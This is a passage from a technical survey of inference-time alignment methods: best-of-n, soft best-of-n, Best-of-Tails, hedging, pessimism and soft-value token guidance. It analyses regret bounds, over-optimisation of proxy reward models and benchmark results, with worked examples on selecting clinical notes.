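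The top-fraction rule with $M=10$ does not depend on the size of the gap between 0.1 and 1. It returns a dangerous note 1% of the time, and its win-rate regret against always returning an excellent note is about 0.01. The chi-squared target gives more weight to higher scores. Even at its best $\beta$, it returns a dangerous note 9.2% of the time, with a regret of about 0.09.

Replacing the scores with ranks would remove most of this disadvantage, but it would also discard useful information whenever a much higher score means a much better note. The example therefore favours the top-fraction rule when a developer trusts the proxy's ranking but not the size of its scores.

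### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. A very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$, and a very large one gives a random draw from the reference model. An equivalent method adds independent Gumbel noise with scale $\beta$ to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this version to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model.

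As $n$ grows, soft best-of-$n$ converges to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. An explicit version follows from Jensen's inequality, which shows that soft best-of-$n$ returns $y$ with probability at least $\pi_\beta(y)/(1+(w(y)-1)/n)$, where $w=\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Averaging the log ratio gives

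$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soft}})\le\log\left(1+\frac{C_\beta-1}{n}\right),$$

where $C_\beta$ is the tilted distribution's coverage coefficient. With uniform scores and $\beta=0.1$, $C_\beta$ is about 5, so 100 draws bring the divergence below 0.04 nats. In the example with one bad output in a thousand, $C_\beta$ is about 915, and the same 100 draws guarantee only 2.3 nats.

The distance from the reference model levels off too. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1

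$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{soft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

For $n=16$ and $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.90 nats, about half the limit for ordinary best-of-16. As $n$ grows, the bound approaches $1/\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches $\log n$, which is looser than the standard formula for best-of-$n$.

Their regret bound measures the proxy's error by

$$\tau_\beta=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r^*-\hat r)^2/\beta}\right].$$

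This quantity lies between the mean squared error, which it approaches for large $\beta$, and the largest squared error on any response, which it approaches for small $\beta$. Let $1/C^*$ be the reference model's probability of the responses with the highest true reward, and $1/\hat C$ the same for the proxy. Compared with always returning a response that is truly best, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tau_\beta}\left(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\right)+\sqrt{2\log\left(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{n}\right)}+\beta\log C^*.$$

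The first term is the loss from proxy error, the second from drawing too few responses and the third from the KL penalty. Only the second depends on $n$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Letting $\beta$ go to zero removes the third term and gives a bound for ordinary best-of-$n$ that contains the proxy's largest error.

Softening improves this bound most when large errors are extremely rare. Suppose $\hat C=C^*=10$ and the proxy is wrong by a full point on one response in a million. With unlimited draws, the bound is 0.53 for $\beta=0.1$ and 6.3 for best-of-$n$. The second value is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proxy's error has the same size on every response, softening only adds the third term. Comparing two upper bounds cannot establish which decoder performs better, but Aminian and colleagues identify the kind of error against which softening could help.

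The bound assumes that each reward is replaced with its rank among the reference model's responses, to spread rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. If the spread were exactly uniform, the best responses would have probability zero and both coefficients would be infinite. The bound is therefore informative only when the top responses have substantial probability, as with short answers. It is hardly ever informative for a page-long clinical note.

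Jain and colleagues obtain the optimal $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ rate for soft best-of-$n$ against any comparator, but they assume that the proxy's errors are normally distributed. Tilting a normal error that is independent of true reward raises its average by exactly $\varepsilon^2/\beta$, which limits over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues note that without such an assumption, the tilted distribution can miss the optimal rate for every choice of $\beta$.

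Jain and colleagues' theorem also requires the number of draws $n$ to be of order $e^{(R_{\max}+\varepsilon)/\beta}$, up to logarithmic factors. At the recommended $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, with $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n$ is about $10^{15}$.

The claim that soft best-of-$n$ "does not get worse" means that the bounds don't rise with $n$ once their conditions hold. True reward can still fall a long way before it reaches the level of the tilted distribution. Choosing $\beta$ still requires the unknown $\varepsilon$ and $C$, or else $\tau_\beta$ and the probability of the truly best responses.

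### Best-of-Tails

Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the form of the penalty for each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence, a family with a parameter $\alpha$ that approaches KL divergence as $\alpha\to1$ and matches the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant factor, at $\alpha=2$. The decoder picks among $n$ responses with weights

$$\left(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

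To set $\alpha$, it sorts the scores from highest to lowest as $r_{(1)},r_{(2)},\dots$ and applies the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, to the top $K$:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

A large $\hat\kappa$ means that many responses score close to the maximum, and it moves $\alpha$ towards 2. The constant $\kappa_0$ sets the midpoint, and Hsu and colleagues set it to the median $\hat\kappa$ over all prompts in their main tests.

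This rule has weaker theoretical support than the others. Hsu and colleagues analyse an upper bound on regret for very large and very small $\kappa$, and call the formula for $\alpha$ a heuristic. For small $\kappa$, reducing $\alpha$ from 2 to 1 improves the bound by only about $2\kappa^3/\beta^2$, which is 0.008 when $\kappa=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$.

The cautious end of Best-of-Tails, $\alpha=2$, also differs from InferenceTimePessimism. Its weights are proportional to $\beta+\hat r$, with no cut-off, so the two rules match only when InferenceTimePessimism's own $\beta$ is at least the mean score. With uniform scores, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the recommended $\beta$ under Huang and colleagues' theorem is about 0.03. Best-of-Tails at $\alpha=2$ can't steer more strongly than InferenceTimePessimism does at $\beta=0.5$, so the theorem's optimality guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

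No theorem covers how the complete rule behaves as $n$ grows. If $\hat\kappa$ converges, the decoder approaches a fixed reweighting of the reference model, which limits the damage from extra draws. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be noisy below 50 draws, and a single response with the maximum score makes it infinite. The developer must also choose $\beta$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$, whose best values depend on the proxy's unknown error.

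### Hedging

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep existing selection rules such as best-of-$n$ and soft best-of-$n$ but tune them to the setting where true reward peaks. They call this hedging, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds that setting.

For best-of-$n$ the idea takes one line of calculus. Let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of responses that outscore a fraction $u$ of the reference model's output. If duplicate draws are unlikely, expected true reward is $\int_0^1g(u)\,nu^{n-1}du$. Treating $n$ as continuous, an interior peak satisfies

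$$\int_0^1g(u)\left(\frac1n+\log u\right)nu^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Suppose $g(u)=u$ for the lowest-scoring 95% of notes and $g(u)=0$ for the highest-scoring 5%. Expected true reward is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 for best-of-4 and falls to 0.39 for best-of-16.

Hedging is meant to avoid larger $n$, so it does not guarantee that larger $n$ is harmless. It depends on the unknown curve $g$, so it requires physicians' grades, as does the method of Schweisthal and colleagues for choosing $n$.

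### The rules applied to eight drafts

Suppose the clinic has eight drafts, A to H, with proxy scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The table shows how often each rule returns each draft. Best-of-2 represents a hedged choice of $n$ and draws two of the eight with replacement. InferenceTimePessimism keeps drawing from the same eight until it accepts one, with a cut-off of 0.6375. Best-of-Tails uses $K=2$, which gives $\hat\kappa=1.04$. We treat this as the median prompt, so $\alpha=1.5$.

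The second-to-last column gives the expected true reward if every score is correct, and the last column gives it if draft A omits an allergy and has a true reward of 0.2.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E–H | Scores correct | A worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-2 | 23.4% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 25.0% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
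| Top fraction, $M=4$ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Soft best-of-8, $\beta=0.1$ | 51.8% | 31.4% | 11.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, $\beta=0.1$ | 39.1% | 32.8% | 20.3% | 7.8% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-Tails, $\beta=0.1$ | 23.9% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The rules steer with different strengths at these settings, so the table doesn't rank them in general. Compared with best-of-8, InferenceTimePessimism loses 0.07 if the scores are right and gains 0.39 if draft A is the bad one. If those are the only two possibilities, best-of-8 is the better choice only when the clinic is more than about 85% sure that draft A deserves its score.

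## What happens to best-of-n in experiments

With a weak reward model, the true reward of best-of-$n$ rises with $n$, peaks and then falls, much as the theorems predict. With a stronger reward model, it often keeps rising to a far larger $n$ than the regret bounds imply is best. The experiments below all concern true reward, although several approximate it with a second model.

### Over-optimisation curves

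Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on its preferences. They then fitted the gain in gold reward as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. With fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the curves are

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

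For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at $n=16$, the gain doesn't return to zero until about $n=4{,}200$. Over that range the fitted damage, $bd^2$, grows fourfold, while the over-optimisation term in the regret bound, $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, grows sixteenfold. So the bound has the right shape, but real damage grew much more slowly than the worst case allows.

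Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty during training raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

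Later experiments checked answers with a program instead of a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used an older reward model, OASST, to select among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by $n=512$. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. With two newer reward models of comparable size, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell, and it was lower than with OASST.

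Bad reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the fall to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, since many of the questions are multiple choice and guessing would score well above that. Failure to follow the required answer format may explain part of it, as in one of Yu and colleagues' GSM8K examples, where a wrong answer with a very high score also ignored the format.

Among earlier observations of over-optimisation, Huang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 paper on imperfect verifiers, *Inference Scaling fLaws*.

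### Best-of-n against pessimism

To compare best-of-$n$ with InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses per prompt from each reference model and drew 50 random subsets for each $n$. The four reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, with 8 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 problems from the MATH dataset, and college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

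The table gives the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single draw, so +10% could mean a rise from 50% to 55%.

| Reference model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-8,192 | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
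| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of selection rule. The paper's tables contain 44 comparisons between the two rules across all tasks, reference models and reward models. If we count a difference as clear only when it exceeds twice the combined standard error, pessimism did better in five comparisons, best-of-$n$ did better in one, and the other 38 showed no clear difference. All five wins for pessimism were with the OASST reward model, four on GSM8K and one on MATH. Best-of-$n$ did better with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM on GSM8K, where pessimism's relative improvement was about ten percentage points lower.

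These comparisons also favour pessimism, because they use its best $\beta$ but fix $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-$n$. When $n$ was also well chosen, the two rules performed about equally well. Sriraman and Block go further, writing that tuned best-of-$n$ mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Block co-wrote both papers, so this isn't just a rival group's reading of the data.

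The main practical benefit of pessimism was that accuracy fell less at large $n$ than it did under best-of-$n$. This held for a range of $\beta$, but avoiding the fall entirely usually required tuning. The tested rule differed slightly from the one in the theorem. It reused the first batch of responses for rejection sampling and returned the best-of-$n$ choice if it accepted none of them. Huang and colleagues attribute small dips in accuracy at low $\beta$ to this fallback.

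On one GSM8K problem, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answer from Gemma-2-2B above every incorrect one, so best-of-$n$ would almost always solve that problem at large $n$. If there are no ties, accuracy on each problem eventually approaches either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the highest-scoring possible answer is correct, though this may take far more than 8,192 draws. When average accuracy levels off at 80%, selection may therefore be failing almost every time on a fifth of the problems.

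The theory predicts little advantage for pessimism on right-or-wrong tasks. These results support that prediction, but they can't show whether pessimism helps more when quality is a matter of degree. Huang and colleagues also ran a small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests, with GPT-4o-mini judging win rates against the reference model. They used 128 requests and five random subsets for each, and the results were too noisy to tell whether either rule did better.

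### Soft selection, tails and hedging

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-$n$ with Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With ARMO-RM as the proxy, larger $n$ raised the normalised harmlessness score from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. With a weaker proxy, ordinary best-of-$n$ got worse at large $n$ and softening reduced the decline, but every score stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the prediction, although the decline that softening prevented was small.

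Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three reference models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,024 draws. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests for which another reward model supplied the true reward. In many settings, the true reward eventually fell with ordinary and soft best-of-$n$, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism and avoided the later decline seen with ordinary and soft best-of-$n$.

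The pessimistic baseline may have been weaker than the original, because Hsu and colleagues write it without the cut-off. If the experiments used this version, some of the baseline's early saturation comes from the missing cut-off. A fair comparison would also give every rule the same number of graded examples for tuning.

Khalaf and colleagues report that their hedging algorithm, HedgeTune, found the peak of the true-reward curve for ordinary best-of-$n$, soft best-of-$n$ and a new variant called Best-of-Poisson. When $n$ was too small, no setting of soft best-of-$n$ could reach the peak, and HedgeTune returned the best available setting.

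Best-of-Poisson samples $n$ responses, where $n$ is one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Changing $\mu$ adjusts the strength of selection continuously. In numerical tests with uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference model was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same expected proxy reward. This efficiency under the proxy doesn't make the proxy any safer to optimise.

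Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward either changes steadily in one direction as $n$ grows or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it needs a further condition. For best-of-$n$, it holds if true reward turns at most once as the proxy's ranking rises. This condition fails if, for example, the good notes are those the proxy ranks between the 74th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.5th and 99.95th. Best-of-$n$ then returns a good note 39% of the time at $n=5$, 20% at $n=50$ and 70% at $n=500$, so a developer who stopped increasing $n$ at the first decline would miss the higher peak.

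Yu and colleagues tried a different form of pessimism, which they call caution. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. At selection time, they subtracted a multiple of this network's prediction error from each response's score, because a large error suggests that the response is unusual and its score may be unreliable. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at $n=512$ from 71.5% to 81.1%. When they trained the small network to predict the features of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy at $n=512$ never exceeded 74.9%.

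Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, the best rule ignored the reward score and picked the response with the smallest prediction error. At $n=512$ this rule reached 11.9% accuracy on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 10.1% and 11.0% for the combined score. Including the reward score therefore lowered accuracy on both tasks, and developers could not have discovered this by adjusting the penalty strength without some checked answers.

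### The n that the bounds recommend

Right-or-wrong questions allow a direct comparison with the regret bound for uniform coverage. With $C_\infty=1/p$, where $p$ is the reference model's accuracy, and the hidden constants set to one, the bound is

$$e^{-pn}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is smallest at $n=5$ when $p=0.7$ and at $n=22$ when $p=0.1$. This $\varepsilon$ is optimistic, because a reward model that is completely wrong about 10% of answers and exact on the rest has $\varepsilon\approx0.32$. For that model, the bound exceeds 1 whenever $n\ge 10$.

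At $n=8{,}192$, the bound can be informative only if the mean squared error is below 1/8,192. The reward models in these tests were almost certainly not that accurate. Yet with the two largest reward models, best-of-8,192 had higher average accuracy than a single draw in all 22 combinations of task, reference model and reward model that Huang and colleagues tabulated. In some settings, accuracy was still not falling at the largest $n$, which is hundreds of times the recommended $n$.

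These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst pattern of errors. For these reward models and tasks, the errors evidently followed a less harmful pattern. But the bound would be a poor guide to choosing $n$, because a developer who followed it with ARMO-RM would have chosen a value far too small.

The win-rate bound is even less informative on these tasks. Two correct answers have the same true reward, but a graded reward model nearly always scores one of them higher, which counts as half an error. The same applies to two incorrect answers. The pairwise error is therefore at least

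$$\tfrac12\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right)\ge\tfrac14,$$

even if the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. With the theorem's constant set to one, the over-optimisation term then exceeds 0.5 from $n=2$, so accuracy on standard maths benchmarks can neither support nor undermine the win-rate theorem. A proper test would need open-ended tasks with few ties and many more judgments than the AlpacaEval experiment had.

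### Can anyone measure the premises?

Coverage is the easiest assumption to measure when a program can check the answers. If $k$ of 20,000 sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimated coverage coefficient is $20{,}000/k$. If none is correct, then with 95% confidence the probability $p$ of a correct answer is below about 3 in 20,000 and the coefficient is above 6,600. Huang and colleagues cite studies of repeated sampling, including *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that ordinary language models have good coverage on standard tasks.

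A high success rate can overstate how well a model covers good reasoning. On a four-option question, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, which gives a coverage coefficient of only 4. If the true reward also required a valid explanation, the coefficient could be far larger. Clinical notes have no answer key, so the clinic would first have to define success, perhaps as a note a physician would sign without changes.

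Measuring $\varepsilon$ is harder, but checkable answers help here too. For each prompt, a researcher could fit an increasing curve from proxy score to the probability of being correct and use the curve's mean squared error as $\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues instead examined the premise by plotting score distributions.

A reward model's general benchmark score doesn't reliably predict its performance in best-of-$n$, because a reward model that does better than another on one task can do worse on a different task. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, ARMO-RM did slightly better than the smaller LLAMA-RM for all four reference models. On MATH, LLAMA-RM did better for all three reference models tested, and the differences were larger. With Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 42% using LLAMA-RM and by 22% using ARMO-RM.

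Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail of the score distribution for each of 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt. They found that some prompts had very few responses near the maximum score while others had many. In principle, this supports choosing a selection rule for each prompt. But their estimator uses only about the top $\sqrt n$ scores from $n$ responses. Under ideal conditions its relative standard error is about 18% with 1,024 responses and 38% with 50, and a score distribution with several peaks can distort the estimate further.

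### How much preference data selection can use

The theorems above take the proxy's error as given, but a developer can often reduce it by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement $M$ comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. (This $p$ has nothing to do with accuracy.) They prove that the gain in true reward from any policy whose KL divergence is at most $K$ is no larger than

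$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the maximum reward achievable at a given divergence. The second arises because comparisons give information only about the responses they include. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among them, and $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses, relevant or not. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

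To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 1,000 varied prompts, formed up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for both best-of-$n$ and tilting. If the data are the limiting factor, a hundredfold increase from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons should raise the gain by only about a quarter.

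The good fit is somewhat surprising because real reward models generalise to responses that no one has compared, which the theoretical model allows only through $p$. The fit also doesn't show which $n$ to use. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, which for best-of-$n$ means roughly $2.7pM$ draws. With 300,000 comparisons, this is about 800 draws if each comparison helps on only one of the 1,000 prompts, and about 800,000 if every comparison helps on all of them. Developers can't observe $p$ directly. The formula is also an upper bound that levels off, so it can't be used to estimate how fast true reward falls if a developer sets $n$ too high.

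### Which predictions remain untested

The best-of-$n$ experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here used reference models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues chose Llama-3.2 partly because other open models may have seen the benchmark questions during training. Leading models also solve nearly all GSM8K problems with a single draw, so selection has little room to improve their accuracy. Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that selection can help a much stronger model, but one can't tell from a single score where its accuracy would peak.

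Theory predicts that pessimism has an advantage when quality comes in degrees, but this still needs a proper test, such as one that grades whole proofs instead of final answers. The top-fraction rule also needs testing, since none of these experiments included it. Adding it would take little extra work, because it needs only the same sampled responses and their scores.

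## Guiding each token with an exact value function

Best-of-$n$ and the other selection rules choose among finished responses. A decoder that steers each token has to act before there is a complete response to score. For example, the reward of a clinical note depends on the whole note, but the decoder must already choose a word after "The patient reports". A value function scores partial responses, so it can guide these choices. If the right value function is known exactly, the decoder samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

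That guarantee applies to the KL-regularised objective $J_\beta$ for the reward $r$ that defines the values. If $r$ is a proxy reward, exact guidance produces the proxy's tilted distribution, including any over-optimisation of the proxy.

### Three values for a partial response

Let $y_{1:h}$ be the first $h$ tokens of a response $y$ that has $H$ tokens in total. Three different quantities go by the name "value" in this literature:

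$$\begin{aligned}V_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(y)\mid y_{1:h}\right],\\V_\beta(y_{1:h})&=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:h}\right],\\V_{\max}(y_{1:h})&=\max_{y_{h+1:H}}r(y).\end{aligned}$$

The expected reward $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's average reward when the reference model finishes it. The soft value $V_\beta$ averages $e^{r/\beta}$ instead, which gives high-reward completions more weight. The maximum $V_{\max}$ is the reward of the best completion, however unlikely.

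All three equal $r$ once the response is finished. Before that, the soft value lies between the other two. It approaches the expected reward as $\beta$ grows, and the highest reward the reference model could produce as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the rewards of the completions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the soft value is exactly $\mu+s^2/(2\beta)$, so for a given mean, it is higher when the final reward is more uncertain. But a rare high reward may raise it only slightly. If one completion in a million has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the maximum is 1, but the soft value at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.002.

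### Why the soft value gives exact samples

Under the tilted distribution, the probability that a response begins with $y_{1:h}$ is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions:

$$\pi_\beta(y_{1:h})=\sum_{y_{h+1:H}}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,e^{V_\beta(y_{1:h})/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the first $h-1$ tokens gives the probability of the next token:

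$$\pi_\beta(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\exp\left(\frac{V_\beta(y_{1:h})-V_\beta(y_{1:h-1})}{\beta}\right).$$

The second value in the exponent is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can multiply each candidate's reference probability by $e^{V_\beta/\beta}$, rescale the results to sum to one, and draw a token. Repeating this until the response is complete yields an exact sample from the tilted distribution, so the shortfall on $J_\beta$ is zero.

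Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for any non-negative weight in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. They credit the same identity to Yang and Klein's 2021 paper on FUDGE, an early method for steering tokens. If the weight is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the target is the reference model's distribution over correct responses only. To sample from it, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the reference model would finish correctly after that token.

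The soft value also satisfies a recursion, known as the soft Bellman equation:

$$V_\beta(y_{1:h})=\max_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1}\sim p}\left[V_\beta(y_{1:h+1})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{1:h})\right)\right\}.$$

Here $p$ ranges over all distributions for the next token, so the soft value is the best balance of reward and divergence that any decoder could achieve from this point on. This includes the effect of steering later tokens.

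### An example with two tokens

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each $a$ or $b$, and the reference model picks both at random. The rewards are 1 for $aa$, 0 for $ab$, and 0.5 for both $ba$ and $bb$. Let $\beta=0.25$.

If the first token is $a$, the expected reward is 0.5, the soft value is 0.83 and the maximum is 1. If it is $b$, all three are 0.5. Expected-reward guidance, which weights tokens by $e^{V_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, therefore gives $a$ and $b$ the same weight. Guidance with the soft value picks $a$ with probability 0.79. A search that takes the token with the highest $V_{\max}$ always picks $a$.

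| Rule | First token is $a$ | $aa$ | $ab$ | $ba$ and $bb$, each | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Expected-reward guidance | 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.741 | 0.302 | 0.666 |
| Soft-value guidance | 0.79 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.656 | 0.717 |
| Maximum-value search | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.386 | 0.653 |

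Maximum-value search gets the most reward but does worst of the three guided rules on the objective, which penalizes its divergence of 1.386 nats, so it is the right choice only if divergence doesn't matter.

Expected-reward guidance diverges less than soft-value guidance, so comparing their rewards at the same $\beta$ isn't quite fair. But a tilted distribution with the same divergence as expected-reward guidance, 0.302 nats (at $\beta\approx0.42$), would still have a higher expected reward, 0.767 compared with 0.741. Stronger steering doesn't close the gap, because expected-reward guidance picks $a$ as the first token half the time at every $\beta$, which caps its expected reward at 0.75.

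The soft value of 0.83 assumes that the decoder chooses the second token. If the second token were instead a patient's unpredictable answer, a first $a$ would be worth only 0.5, because the decoder couldn't make the good answer more likely. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore derives the log-average formula assuming that each choice fully determines what comes next. This holds when a decoder only adds tokens to a text, but not when it converses with someone or calls a tool whose output is random.

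### What controlled decoding optimises

The controlled decoding method of Mudgal and colleagues uses expected-reward guidance. Their strength parameter $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. At each partial response, their decoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1}\sim p}\left[V_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h+1})\right]-V_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{1:h})\right)$$

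over distributions $p$ for the next token. The first two terms are the gain in expected reward from steering this one token. The solution is $p\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{V_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, by the same argument that gave the tilted distribution, with a single token in place of the response and $V_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the reward.

This objective is closely related to $J_\beta$. Add up the expression above over all the steps of a response and average over the responses that a policy $\pi$ produces. The gains in expected reward telescope, leaving the final reward minus the reference model's average. The divergences for single tokens add up to the divergence for the whole response. The total is therefore

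$$J_\beta(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)],$$

which differs from the whole-response objective only by a constant. Controlled decoding maximises each term of this sum separately, without considering how the current token affects the later terms. In the two-token example, a first $a$ gains nothing at the first step, but it allows a gain of 0.33 at the second, after subtracting the penalty. A first $b$ allows none. Controlled decoding ignores this difference, because $V_{\text{ref}}$ assumes that the reference model will write the rest.

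Mudgal and colleagues still compare methods by the trade-off between reward and whole-response divergence. They point out that this comparison favours training methods that optimise that trade-off directly.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of guidance earn very different rewards. Going left always earns 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the reference model picks an option worth 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise picks one worth 0. The expected reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so controlled decoding goes left more and more reliably as $\beta$ falls, and its reward approaches 0.1. But the soft value on the right is 0.70 at $\beta=0.1$, so soft-value guidance increasingly goes right and picks the better option, and its reward approaches 1.

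They add that controlled decoding can also have the larger divergence, which is true, but in fewer cases than their theorem suggests. If the reference model goes left with probability $p_L$ and right with probability $p_R$, they give limiting divergences of $\log(1/p_L)$ for controlled decoding and $\log(1/p_R)$ for soft-value guidance. The second leaves out the choice made after going right, which adds $\log20$, or about 3 nats. Controlled decoding therefore has the larger divergence only if the reference model is more than 20 times as likely to go right as left.

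On tasks with right and wrong answers, the two methods rank the candidate tokens in the same order, but steer with different strength. If the reference model would finish correctly with probability $q$, the exact weight is

$$e^{V_\beta/\beta}=1+q\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right),$$

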